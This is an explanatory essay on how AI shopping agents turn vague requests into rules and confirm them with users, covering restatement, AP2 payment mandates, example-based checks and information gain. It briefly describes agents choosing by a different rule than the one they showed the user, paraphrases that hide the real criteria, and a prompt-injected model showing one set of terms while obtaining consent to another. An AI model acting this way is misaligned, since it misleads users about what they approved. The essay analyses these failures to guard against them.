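# Confirming an AI agent's reading of the user's criteria before it acts

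## How a vague request becomes a rule, and what there is to confirm

A delegated agent is an AI system that chooses and acts for a person, for example by booking a flight or buying a washing machine. People rarely give it a complete specification. They ask for something "reliable", "fairly priced" or "ethically sourced", but a computer can't sort a product catalogue by those terms. The agent has to replace each term with something it can look up and compare, such as a star rating, a price limit or the presence of a certificate. Confirming the criteria means checking these replacements with the person before the agent acts on them.

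An agent is a delegate because it has authority to act on behalf of someone else, the principal. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, adds that the principal sets the bounds of that authority and can revoke it. Economists have long studied the same arrangement between people as the principal–agent problem, in which the person who does the work may have other motives or withhold information. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply the problem to AI and note that an incomplete statement of the objective is enough for an agent to go wrong, even if it has no hidden motive. Two of the properties they list as making a task harder to delegate apply to shopping by vague request: success depends more on preference than on fact, and the effects can be hard to undo.

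Researchers on human–computer interaction have argued for some years that a system should check its reading of a request. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) calls the goal "specification alignment". The user describes an outcome or the system infers one, the user confirms that the system's interpretation matches their own, and the two refine it until it does. The check can come during or after the work, since fixing a nearly right result is sometimes easier than fixing the description. Terry and colleagues want it to come first when actions cost a lot, affect safety or cannot be undone. In *ADEPTS*, D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues at Meta (2025) write that the agent should clarify and confirm "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". This condition is hard to apply because an agent that has misread a word may register no uncertainty.

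Confirming criteria differs from three similar practices. An open question ("What do you mean by reliable?") requires the user to state the rule, whereas confirmation gives the user a rule to accept or correct. Approving a list of steps (search three shops, compare, order) settles how the agent will work, but the agent can follow every step with the wrong idea of "reliable". Approving a finished purchase settles only that choice, and the user has to guess which rule produced it. Terry and colleagues similarly distinguish between agreeing on what to do, agreeing on how to do it and checking the output. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) treats each of these as a separate way for a deployed system to fail, one that tests of the answers alone will miss.

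Approving a rule is attractive because one approval covers many choices. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, point out that institutions already delegate this way. In their worked example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent first turns the request into explicit acceptance criteria (arrive before the meeting, stay in the same cabin class) and a limit on its own authority. It may act alone only on domestic trips, in the same cabin, with a fare increase of at most 200. If the request gives no meeting time, that field is left empty and the agent has to ask. Armesto and Kolb offer this as a framework for others to test, so it supports the logic of approving rules but doesn't show that people do it well.

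### Four washing machines

In this invented example, a user asks an agent for a reliable washing machine at a fair price from an ethical maker. Four models are for sale. A model's repair rate is the share of its machines that need a repair within five years.

| Machine | Price (euros) | Star rating | Five-year repair rate | Certificate | Under the agent's rule | Under the user's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
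| A | 430 | 4.6 | 22% | parent company only | passes, cheapest | fails |
| B | 520 | 4.4 | 9% | factory | passes | passes, cheapest |
| C | 545 | 4.2 | 6% | factory | fails | passes |
| D | 610 | 4.7 | 5% | none | fails | fails |

The agent decides to require a rating of at least 4.3, a price of at most 550 euros and an ethical certificate of any kind, and to buy the cheapest machine that meets all three criteria. C's rating is too low. D is too expensive and has no certificate. A and B both qualify, and A costs 90 euros less, so the agent buys A.

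Suppose the user had judged the four machines knowing all the facts. They would have accepted a machine only if its repair rate was at most 10%, the factory itself held a certificate, and the price was within the same limit of 550 euros. A fails on repair rate and certificate, and D fails again on price and certificate. B and C pass, and B is the machine the user wanted because it is 25 euros cheaper.

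The agent's rule leads to a machine that is more than twice as likely as B to need a repair and comes from a factory without a certificate, even though a sensible shop assistant might propose each part of the rule and someone who heard it read out quickly would probably agree. Mistakes of this kind are also hard to notice afterwards. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan et al., 2024) distinguishes what the agent should achieve from the preferences it should respect along the way. Its example of a misread goal is a business trip that an agent plans as a holiday, with a resort far from the meeting. The traveller can see that something has gone wrong, whereas the owner of machine A has a working washing machine with excellent reviews and may not find out about the repair rate until year three.

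### Several honest rules for one word

The star rating in the agent's rule is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quality. Some proxies match the quality much more closely than others, but even specialists in measuring reliability don't agree on one definition of it.

In the United States, Consumer Reports' *Which Brands Make the Most Reliable Washing Machines?* estimates the likelihood that a new machine will develop problems or break within five years, using members' experience with 108,608 machines. The most common problem in that survey was tangled laundry, at 10%, followed by smells and mould. A user who takes "reliable" to mean "does not break down" might count none of these. In Britain, *Which washing machine brand is the most reliable?* (Jakeman, 2018, now with results from July 2025) describes the formula used by the consumer group Which?. Half the score depends on the share of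 a brand's machines that develop a fault, a quarter on the average time to the first fault and a quarter on how much the faults disrupt daily use. Both organisations rate brands, but the agent has to buy a particular model.

A French government order sets the scoring of a durability index for household washing machines. According to *Indices de durabilité et de réparabilité*, a guide from the retailer Materiel.net, the reliability part of the index covers resistance to wear, ease of maintenance and whether there is a commercial guarantee. None of these is a count of breakdowns. An agent could adopt any of the three definitions in good faith and truthfully tell the user it was choosing by "reliability", but its ranking of the same machines could change with the definition.

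Star ratings are a good deal further from the mark. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared the average user ratings of 1,272 products with Consumer Reports scores and found little agreement. The ratings did not predict resale prices either. In the university's announcement, CU Boulder (2016), de Langhe puts the chance that the higher-rated of two items performs objectively better at 57%, where a coin toss would give 50%. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, replied that a low correlation should surprise nobody, given some unresolved statistical issues and the variety of people and purposes behind the ratings. That is a fair objection to treating test scores as the truth about quality. It does not rescue the agent's rule, though. If ratings pool the purposes of many different buyers, a cut-off at 4.3 is a weak guide to one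 buyer's worry about repairs. (The ratings came from Amazon and are now a decade old, so the exact figure may have moved.)

"Ethical" has a similar problem, though better information is sometimes available. Social Accountability International, the body behind the SA8000 standard for working conditions, requires a certificate that covers several sites to list every address, so an agent could check whether the factory that builds the machine is on the list. A criterion of "any certificate" ignores that information. In the example, only "a fair price" keeps its meaning when it becomes a rule, and only because the user and agent happened to agree on 550 euros. The user could as easily have meant a price in line with similar machines, or one high enough to allow decent wages at the factory.

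### The two gaps

Three things have to match for the user to get the right machine. The user's meaning is what they would, on reflection, accept in each case as "reliable", "fair" and so on. The stated rule is the set of computable criteria that the agent shows the user for approval. The rule in use is the pattern that the agent's choices follow, which may differ from the stated rule. Confirmation has to check the stated rule against both the user's meaning and the rule in use.

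*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) makes a similar distinction between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy objective the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does in operation). One example is a résumé-screening tool that Amazon engineers built to find strong candidates. They trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired, and it learned to give lower scores to résumés with words such as "women's". The designer of a machine-learning system has seen the objective because they wrote it, but when a shopper delegates to an agent, the agent writes the rule, so someone has to show it to the shopper.

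Suppose the agent shows the user the rating rule from the example, the user agrees to it, and the agent buys A. The fault lies in the first gap, since the agent did what it said it would. Now suppose the agent shows the correct rule, with the 10% repair rate and the certified factory, and the user agrees, but the agent then picks whichever machine under 550 euros has the most stars. It buys A again, and the fault lies in the second gap, since the agent didn't follow the correct rule that the user approved. Bansal and colleagues warn of both cases when they write that stating one's preferences achieves little if the agent misunderstands or ignores them. The second case is a real concern, because agents in experiments have departed from criteria they had stated.

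Let *X* be any set of machines on offer, and let *U(X)*, *S(X)* and *R(X)* be the machines that the user's meaning, the stated rule and the rule in use pick out of it. The first gap is open if *U(X)* ≠ *S(X)* for at least one *X*, and the second if *S(X)* ≠ *R(X)* for at least one *X*. A distortion is a difference of either sort, meaning one that changes which machines are picked from some *X*. If the agent writes "under 551 euros" where the user would say "at most 550", and shops price in whole euros, only the wording differs, so there is no distortion.

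The phrase "at least one" matters because a single purchase can be right by luck. An agent might state the correct rule but actually buy the highest-rated machine with a certified factory, whatever it costs. From the four machines on sale, it picks B, which is what the user wanted. If B's price rose to 560 euros, the stated rule would select C, but the agent would still buy B. The gaps can also cancel out. An agent that says it chooses by stars but actually chooses by repair rates may buy the right machine under the wrong description, which does no harm until somebody relies on the description.

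Of the three, the user's meaning is the hardest to pin down, because it may not be fully formed when the user types the request. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) sorts product features by what a person needs to have a preference about them. For some features, such as price, a question is enough. For others, people need to see examples, and for a last group, which economists call credence features, they need an explanation. In the study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and were taken through ten features. Every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

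Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, and in its clothing part, sustainability and toxin-free certification count as credence features for every simulated shopper. This classification comes from a formula applied to purchase histories, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the washing-machine case. A user who asks for "an ethical maker" may have no view on parent companies and factories until someone explains that one can hold a certificate without the other. An agent that explains this helps form the user's meaning as well as reading it, which is why the definition includes the words "after thinking about it".

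Other benchmarks add complications. The simulated shoppers in *AcCoRD* (2026) leave some preferences out of the request, have soft preferences for which they will accept a less satisfying substitute, and ask for some things that no product offers. They also have "triggered preferences" about niche options that a shopper would be unlikely to think of unprompted. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), the instructions require the shopping agent to keep hard constraints, soft preferences, confirmed requirements and unresolved uncertainties separate. This keeps the agent from treating a guess as something the user said, but the record is internal and becomes a stated rule only when the user sees it.

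### Kinds of distortion

Distortions come in five kinds, and only the last of them belongs to the second gap.

- Wrong proxy: the agent measures something other than what the user cares about, such as stars in place of repairs, or a certificate held by the parent company in place of one held by the factory.
- Wrong threshold: the agent measures the right thing and draws the line in the wrong place. With a repair-rate limit of 25%, machine A would count as reliable.
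- Missing criterion: the rule leaves out something the user would insist on, for instance that the machine must fit a 60-centimetre space under the counter.
- Wrong weight: the criteria are right and the balance between them is wrong. "Then the cheapest" ignores every difference except price among the machines that pass, while some users would happily pay the extra 25 euros for C and its lower repair rate.
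- Stated rule not followed: the agent shows the user one rule and chooses by another.

A rule can contain several distortions that hide one another. The agent's rule in the example has two wrong proxies. If the user corrects only the certificate criterion, the agent rules out A and buys B. It also buys B if the user corrects only the reliability criterion. B is the right machine, so in either case the user has no reason to look further. But if the user has corrected the certificate criterion and not the star rating, and B then sells out, the agent will reject C, the machine the user would now want, because of its 4.2 rating, and report that nothing on sale qualifies.

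### Five positions on how to confirm

People who design and study these agents disagree about how best to reveal distortions. Some think the agent should restate its criteria in plain words, much as the mandates in agent payment protocols record what a user has authorised, so that the user can correct any that are wrong. Others want the agent to show the user a washing machine close to the edge of a criterion, or one that passes under one plausible reading and fails under another, and ask whether the user would accept it. A third group wants the agent to preview what it is about to choose, and what it would choose if a criterion changed, because they think people judge a washing machine more easily than a rule. Advocates of trade-off notices want the agent to tell the user when criteria conflict and what the trade-off is, such as paying 90 euros more for a repair rate of 9% instead of 22%.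 Still others think the agent should rarely ask for confirmation, because every check takes up the user's time and patience and most errors are easy to fix.

Designers often combine these. An agent might restate its three criteria, present machine A as the doubtful case, and then order the detergent without asking anything.

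## The case for restating the criteria in words

In a restatement, the agent describes in words the criteria it has settled on, and the user accepts or corrects them. For the washing machine, it might write:

> I'll treat a machine as reliable if buyers on the shop's website give it at least 4.3 stars out of 5. It must cost no more than 550 euros, and its maker or the maker's parent company must have an ethical certificate. Of the machines that pass, I'll buy the cheapest.

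That is 53 words, which most adults can read in about fifteen seconds. It also covers the whole rule, so the user can correct both wrong proxies, the stars and the parent company, in one reply instead of catching one and missing the other.

The agent can restate the criteria before it has looked at any washing machines. Methods that rely on examples need a catalogue, and sometimes there isn't one, as with concert tickets that haven't gone on sale. At other times the catalogue changes while the agent waits for a lower price. A restatement also leaves a record. If the machine breaks down in its third year, the user, the shop or the bank can look up what the user agreed to.

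### Grounding, readback and teach-back

The theory behind restatement comes from the study of conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan (1991) describe talking as joint work, in which one person presents something, the other gives evidence of having understood it, and they move on once both believe that the understanding is good enough for their purpose. They call this process grounding. The purpose determines how much evidence people want. A nod is enough for gossip, but someone taking down a phone number usually repeats the digits. People also try to keep their combined effort low, so a few extra words are worthwhile if they prevent a long correction later. On that reasoning, an agent should restate the user's criteria before buying a washing machine, because reading a short paragraph is far less work than sending the machine back.

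Aviation rules make the practice compulsory. When an air traffic controller gives a pilot an altitude or a runway, the pilot reads it back and the controller listens for mistakes. This works well because the controller knows exactly what the answer should be and most of the items are numbers and names with only one meaning. Readback gives much less protection against an ambiguous phrase. At Tenerife in 1977, the co-pilot of a KLM jumbo jet read back a route clearance and added that the aircraft was "at take-off". The controller took this to mean that it was waiting in position and answered "OK". The aircraft was already accelerating down the runway, and it hit another jumbo jet, killing 583 people. A user and an agent can also repeat the word "reliable" to each other while meaning different things.

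In medicine, the equivalent practice is teach-back. A doctor or nurse explains something, such as how to take a new medicine, and asks the patient to explain it back in their own words. The patient does the restating because they are the one who has to follow the instructions at home. Asking "Do you understand?" is less informative because patients who don't understand can also say yes, sometimes out of embarrassment. If a patient wrongly explains that they will take two tablets whenever they feel dizzy, the doctor knows what to go over again.

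When a user delegates to an agent, the agent receives the request, so it makes sense for the agent to restate it, as a pilot reads back an instruction. But the restatement also contains criteria the user never mentioned, such as star ratings, a cut-off at 4.3, or certificates held by a parent company. The user is receiving these for the first time, like a patient hearing a doctor's instructions. In teach-back, the patient explains the instructions so that the doctor can check their understanding, whereas here the user only says yes. The restatement therefore gives the user evidence of how the agent read the request, but gives the agent little evidence that the user has understood the rule. The agent could ask the user to explain the rule back, but that would lose the speed that made restatement attractive.

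The user is also a less certain judge than the controller, who issued the clearance and knows what it was. A user who hasn't yet worked out what they mean by "ethical" has nothing definite to compare the restatement with.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google and its partners have made restatement a step in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets an agent pay for things while giving shops and banks proof of what the user authorised. If the user is present, they approve the final cart. In "human not present" mode, the user agrees to conditions in advance and then leaves, which is closer to approving a rule. One example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available.

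The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each starts "open", with constraints but no particular purchase, and becomes "closed" when the agent ties it to a specific cart. In version 0.2, an autonomous purchase goes as follows.

1. The user sets a task. The agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user confirms that it may go ahead in their absence.
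2. The agent writes the constraints into an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
3. A "Trusted Surface", such as a digital wallet or a browser, displays the contents of the mandates, verifies the user's identity (by fingerprint, for instance), obtains consent and signs.
4. The user leaves. The agent puts together a cart, the merchant signs it, and the agent closes both mandates by signing them with its own key and linking them to that cart.
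5. The provider of the user's payment credentials checks the payment against the payment constraints and releases a token that the merchant can charge.
6. The merchant checks the cart against every constraint in the checkout mandate before taking the money.
7. The merchant and its payment processor issue signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute along with the mandates.

The Trusted Surface has to be "non-agentic", which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines as running on deterministic code with no language model. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message hijacks a model's behaviour, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. If a language model controlled the consent screen, it could show the user one set of conditions and obtain a signature on another.

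These precautions begin once the agent has decided what the user wants. How the agent decides this is outside AP2's scope. The merchant's check protects against part of the second gap, since an agent that strays outside the constraints can't complete the purchase. Users protect against the first gap, between what they mean and the stated rule, by reading what the agent repeats back and what the Trusted Surface displays.

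### Could a mandate contain the word "reliable"?

Version 0.2 of AP2 defines ten types of constraint. Two apply to the cart. One lists the allowed merchants, and the other lists the acceptable items and the quantity of each. The other eight apply to the payment. Seven of these set a price range, a total budget, a range of dates, how often the agent may reuse the mandate, who may receive the money, which cards or accounts the agent may use, and which payment services may handle the transfer. The eighth ties the payment to its checkout mandate.

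The 550-euro limit fits into the price range, but none of the ten types can express "reliable" or "ethical" as a quality. A merchant decides whether an item is acceptable by looking for its identification number, usually a stock code, on the mandate's list. An agent could approximate "ethical" by allowing only certain shops, but it would have to judge the shops first, and the user asked about the maker.

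So the agent in the example has to apply its star-rating rule before it writes the mandate. It lists machines A and B as acceptable items and sets the price limit. The user sees two model names and a price, with no mention of 4.3 stars or parent companies, and signs. The agent then orders A. The provider of the user's payment credentials sees that 430 euros is within the limit and releases the token, and the merchant finds A on the list and completes the sale. Every check succeeds, but the user ends up with a machine that has a 22% repair rate. The agent also couldn't buy C under this mandate if A and B sold out, although C meets all the user's real criteria. The concert tickets raise the same problem, because "close to the main stage" has to become a list of ticket numbers, and someone has to decide which tickets count as close.

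Developers can add new constraints to AP2, but each one needs a unique type, a schema describing its fields and an algorithm for evaluating it. "A five-year repair rate of at most 10% in a named survey" could meet those requirements, and so could "built at a factory listed on an SA8000 certificate". Someone would have to choose a measure for "reliable" before it could meet them, and the user needs to check that choice. Merchants must treat any constraint they don't recognise as failed, so a shop that hadn't implemented the repair-rate constraint would have to refuse the agent's order. It could still bring the user back to approve the cart.

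In an earlier design, described in AP2's *Life of a Transaction*, the user approves the agent's understanding of their intent, and the resulting "Intent Mandate" gives the merchant a natural-language description of the goal. The merchant then decides whether they can meet it. A request for "a reliable washing machine" could have reached the merchant in those words, but no computer could have checked the cart against it, and the merchant would have had their own idea of what counts as reliable. Version 0.2 replaces the description with constraints that software can enforce.

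That choice also affects the value of the record. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, describes mandates as "a durable record of consent". He expects such records to help settle whether a purchase stayed within the limits the user set. The record would show that the purchase of machine A did. If the user complained that the machine wasn't reliable, the mandate would show that they had signed a list that included it, but not why it was on the list. A restatement that named the star rating would be a better record for settling that complaint, provided somebody kept it with the mandate.

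Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance. In April 2026 the alliance announced that its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, was developing specifications for purchases by agents. The group was starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which FIDO's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes as a foundation to evaluate and develop further. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still described the main pieces, including ways for users to authorise what an agent may do and auditable limits on its transactions, as "work ahead" in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). The list of constraint types could therefore still change before FIDO finishes a standard.

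### Three ways to write a restatement

How much a restatement reveals depends on how the agent produces it. The simplest method is to have ordinary code copy each part of the rule into a fixed template. A language model can instead read the rule and describe it, or rephrase the user's request without looking at the rule. The results look similar, and the rephrased request may well be the most pleasant to read.

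| Method | What the user might see | Is the star rating visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Template filled from the rule | "Average star rating: at least 4.3. Price: at most 550 euros. Certificate: any, including parent company. Then: cheapest." | Yes |
| Model describes the rule | "I'll look for well-reviewed machines up to 550 euros from certified makers and buy the cheapest." | Partly |
| Model rephrases the request | "You'd like a dependable washing machine at a reasonable price from a responsible manufacturer." | No |

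The user will probably approve the rephrased request, because they asked for a reliable machine at a fair price from an ethical maker and the agent has only changed the wording slightly. The agent then applies its star-rating rule and buys A. The user hasn't approved that rule, because the agent never showed it to them, but their earlier agreement now looks like consent.

One way to detect this is to change the rule and see whether the text changes. Suppose a developer replaces the star rating with the correct limit on repair rates. The template now produces a different line, and a competent description by a model would change too. The rephrased request stays the same whether the rule is good, bad or missing, because it depends only on what the user typed.

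A template always passes this test if it prints every field and labels the fields accurately. A form that printed "Reliability: at least 4.3" would hide the proxy almost as well as the paraphrase does. Templates can also only describe kinds of criteria that a designer anticipated. A model can describe an unusual rule and explain an unfamiliar term, but it may obscure the detail that matters. "Well-reviewed" in the table is accurate, but a hurried user could easily take it to mean that experts had tested the machines. "Certified makers" leaves out the parent company. For a sizeable purchase, it seems sensible to have code print the measures and numbers and let the model add the explanation around them.

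### PISTA's list of inferred decisions

A useful restatement focuses on what the user left unsaid. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built PISTA, an agent that does this in Microsoft Excel. They first watched eight people use an early prototype. Three struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions and typed broad requests that left important decisions to the agent.

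PISTA therefore starts by showing an overview of its planned actions and an editable list of decisions it has inferred, such as how to handle missing values. The user can add, remove, reorder or reword the items before the agent changes the spreadsheet. A similar list for the washing machine might contain "Judge reliability by average star rating", "Accept a certificate held by the parent company" and "If several machines pass, buy the cheapest". The user typed none of these, so the agent could have guessed any of them wrong. A list also makes correction easy, since the user can edit one line without changing the rest.

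Sabouri and colleagues then tested PISTA with 16 people, most of them graduate students. Each did one financial spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with a simpler version that changed the spreadsheet directly and summarised its work afterwards. Participants met 53% of the task requirements with PISTA and 50% with the simpler version, and detected an average of 2.12 problems per session compared with 1.75. With so few people, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

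The comments about the list were more encouraging. Nine of the 16 used it, and five participants said it had flagged discrepancies they would have missed. But the study compared whole systems, and PISTA also paused at each step, explained its formulas and let users try alternative branches, so we can't tell how much the list contributed to the results. One participant said they trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. If a restatement makes users check less carefully, they are more likely to miss any error it doesn't reveal.

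The earlier research that Sabouri and colleagues cite is mixed. SQLucid, a tool for querying databases, showed people a plain-language explanation of each query and let them edit it, and non-experts did their tasks more accurately. This is close to the best kind of restatement, because the explanation comes from the query that the computer will run. But He and colleagues found that an agent's flawed but plausible-sounding plans can easily mislead people.

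### Naming the measure, the threshold and the source

The usual objection to restatement is that people agree to general words. "Reliable", "dependable" and "good quality" all sound right, and the proxy stays out of sight behind them. This is a fair description of the rephrased request, but words can be as specific as the rule itself. For reliability, the agent could write:

> I have no repair data for these models, so I'm using the average star rating on the shop's website, with a minimum of 4.3. Star ratings are a weak guide to breakdowns.

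A user who cares about repairs now has reason to object and can do so without comparing any machines. They might tell the agent to find a repair survey or to stick to brands they already trust. The source matters as much as the measure, because organisations that score reliability define it differently. An informed user can question "reliable according to the French index", and the agent can explain the index to everyone else.

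The last sentence of that restatement is important because many people have never had reason to wonder how well stars predict repairs, and the bare phrase "at least 4.3 stars" might reassure them. The certificate needs a similar sentence about parent companies and factories. Explaining every criterion lengthens the restatement from one short paragraph to three or four, and some users will stop reading. An agent can limit this by explaining only the criteria where it had to guess or settle for poor data, so it can leave the price limit unexplained.

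Specific wording helps less with some other distortions. If the rule omits the 60-centimetre space under the counter, the restatement omits it too, and the user has to notice that something is missing. A threshold is also hard to judge, even when the agent states it exactly. A user who reads "at least 4.3 stars" can't tell from those words that the cut-off rejects machine C, which has 4.2 stars and needs fewer repairs than either of the machines that pass.

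## The case for showing borderline and distinguishing cases

Someone with no opinion about "at least 4.3 stars" may have a firm opinion about a particular washing machine. The agent could describe one and ask:

> This model averages 4.6 stars, but 22% of the machines need a repair within five years. Would you call it reliable?

Most people can answer in a few seconds, without defining "reliable" first. If the user says no, the agent learns that a high star rating isn't enough. To get the same correction from a restatement, the agent might have had to add a warning about star ratings.

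The difference between judging a rule and judging an instance is greatest when the rule is technical. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from database queries. Someone asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One program lists the first names of cat owners and those of dog owners, then returns the names that appear on both lists. Even an expert could read that program and approve it. But if Alice Jones owns only a dog and Alice Smith owns only a cat, the program returns "Alice", and anyone looking at those two students can see that this is wrong.

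The example about stars and repairs is a distinguishing case because two plausible readings of "reliable" give different answers on it. A borderline case lies close to the edge of a single criterion, as Machine C does with 4.2 stars when the cut-off is 4.3. A user who sees that C has a 6% repair rate can tell that the cut-off is badly placed, or that stars are the wrong thing to measure. Examples can also reveal a missing criterion. If the description gives the machine's width, a user with a 60-centimetre space may notice that it won't fit, although neither they nor the agent had thought to mention size.

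### Typical examples settle very little

The choice of example matters. Suppose the agent illustrates its star-rating rule with machine B, which has 4.4 stars and a repair rate of 9%. The user agrees that B is reliable, but B passes under both the user's meaning and the agent's rule. The answer therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other, and the agent buys A.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) measured how often language models write software tests that fail to distinguish between two readings of a request. Each of 40 programming tasks left one question open. For instance, a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere might not specify what to do with a negative radius. A test with a radius of 3.5 gives the same result under both readings, but a radius of −2 produces an error message under one and a negative volume under the other. Of 600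 sets of tests from three models, 42.7% contained no test that separated the two readings.

Asking a model for a distinguishing case doesn't guarantee one either. Mitsui found that models often named an open question correctly but then proposed an input that gave the same result under both answers. The remedy is to have the model write two throwaway programs that differ on the open question, run both on the input, and keep it only if the results differ. The person then chooses between the two results. With this check, two models each found a distinguishing input for 37 of the 40 questions, although a few of those inputs exposed another difference between the programs or were unusable for other reasons. Mitsui didn't measure how much effort the choice takes people.

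An agent buying a washing machine can use the same check. Before showing the user a case, it should apply each candidate rule to that case and confirm that the results differ.

### Choosing a case by information gain

Suppose the agent assigns probabilities to three readings of "reliable": 0.5 to a high star rating, 0.3 to a low repair rate and 0.2 to a long warranty. It could get these numbers by having a language model interpret the request many times and counting how often each reading turns up.

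The agent then needs a measure of how much it can expect to learn from a case. The usual measure starts from entropy, which expresses the uncertainty in a set of probabilities *p* over readings *h*:

*H(p)* = −Σ *p(h)* log₂ *p(h)*

The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. For the three readings of "reliable", the entropy is 1.49 bits. The expected information gain of a case *x* is the entropy before the user answers minus the average entropy afterwards, weighting each possible answer *r* by its probability:

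*IG(x)* = *H(p)* − Σ *P(r | x)* *H(p | r, x)*

If machine A had a short warranty, it would pass only under the star-rating reading. A user who never makes mistakes would then be equally likely to say "yes, that's reliable" or "no". A "yes" leaves one reading and no uncertainty, while a "no" leaves repair rate at 0.6 and warranty at 0.4, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. On average, the question therefore reduces entropy by 1 bit, to 0.49 bits. The reduction would be 0.88 bits for a machine that passed only on repair rate, 0.72 for one that passed only on warranty, and zero for one that passed under all three readings.

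Real users misread descriptions and answer in a hurry. Suppose this one gives the right answer 80% of the time. After each answer, the agent applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each reading by the chance of that answer if the reading were correct, then rescales the products to add up to 1. For a "no" to machine A, the products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for stars, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for repairs and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for warranty. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.5, gives the new probabilities.

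| Reading of "reliable" | Before | After "no" from a user who never errs | After "no" from a user who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Repair rate | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Warranty length | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The same question now gives the agent only about 0.28 bits of information, because the agent can't rule out any reading. But it can keep asking. If the next machine passes only on repair rate and the user says "yes", the probability of the repair-rate reading rises from 0.48 to 0.79.

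If a user never errs, the most informative question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) derives this rule for programming by example, where software infers a program from a few sample inputs and outputs. The paper also shows that planning the shortest possible series of questions is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case, so its system picks the best next question each time.

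The agent can also use borderline cases to find a threshold efficiently. If the user's limit on repairs is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 1 to 32, the agent should start in the middle and keep halving the range. A user with a limit of 10% would reject a machine at 17%, accept one at 9%, reject 13%, reject 11% and accept 10%. Five answers are enough if the user is consistent. Few people could reliably tell 10% from 11%, but the agent can stop earlier if no machine on sale falls in the remaining range.

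Information gain has a weakness because it counts everything the agent could learn, whether or not it affects the purchase. After the "no" from a user who never errs, another well-chosen case would yield 0.97 bits by distinguishing the repair-rate reading from the warranty reading. But if both readings lead the agent to buy B, the answer won't change today's purchase. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how much an answer would improve the agent's action and subtracts a penalty for asking. When planning household tasks for simulated users, this method satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than choosing questions by information gain, while asking fewer. An agent that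 will reuse the rule should still consider later purchases, since the difference between repair rate and warranty could matter as soon as B sells out.

### APEL and the tiny databases

Zhong and colleagues built an early working version of this method, called APEL. It let people who couldn't read SQL, a language for database queries, choose between candidate translations of an English question by looking at the results each one returned.

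1. Codex, a language model for code that OpenAI released in 2021, wrote many candidate programs. APEL grouped those that behaved alike and kept the 16 most frequent groups, using their frequencies as probabilities.
2. APEL generated large random databases and kept the one with the highest expected information gain.
3. It repeatedly deleted 5% of the records at random, trying to lose as little information as possible, until the database had at most 30 records.
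4. A person saw the English question, the small database and up to six possible results, and picked the correct result or "none of the above".
5. APEL updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule and asked about another database if it was still unsure, up to three times.

The small databases made the task manageable. The original sample databases contained 33,295 records on average, while those in the human study averaged about eight. Their small size also allowed repeated questions. In a simulation with a perfect annotator, one question about an original database led to the right program 86% of the time. One question about a constructed database did so 81% of the time, and asking up to three questions raised the figure to 91%.

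For the human study, Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had no computer science degree and had never used SQL. The students watched a 12-minute video and then answered 240 questions, most of which went to two or three students each. They picked the correct result 72% of the time. When APEL combined their answers with Codex's probabilities, it chose the right program for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for Codex alone. The database experts who originally wrote programs for the same questions also scored 75%.

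The tie with the experts deserves some caution because two of the researchers used APEL itself to write the answer key, correcting 61 of the experts' 240 programs. The lead contact for the original dataset agreed with the corrections, but a key made with APEL could still favour the kinds of distinction APEL brings out. The improvement over Codex is more persuasive because it shows that people who make mistakes can still correct a model's choice between rules they can't read, by answering questions about small examples.

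The students were also interpreting other people's questions. Asked to count Kyle's friends in a database with two Kyles, some wasted time guessing which one the writer meant. A shopper can settle such a question by deciding what they want, which is easier than guessing, but they may have to form a preference on the spot. Some students found the work boring and said they wouldn't do it again, so a long series of questions from an agent may also put users off.

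Some later work uses the same mathematics without showing examples. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) describes a system that uses information gain to choose which ambiguity to resolve, then describes the alternatives in words, such as the database columns the person might mean. Descriptions are quicker to read than examples, but the person has to understand the alternatives from the descriptions alone.

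### Finding doubtful cases in everyday instructions

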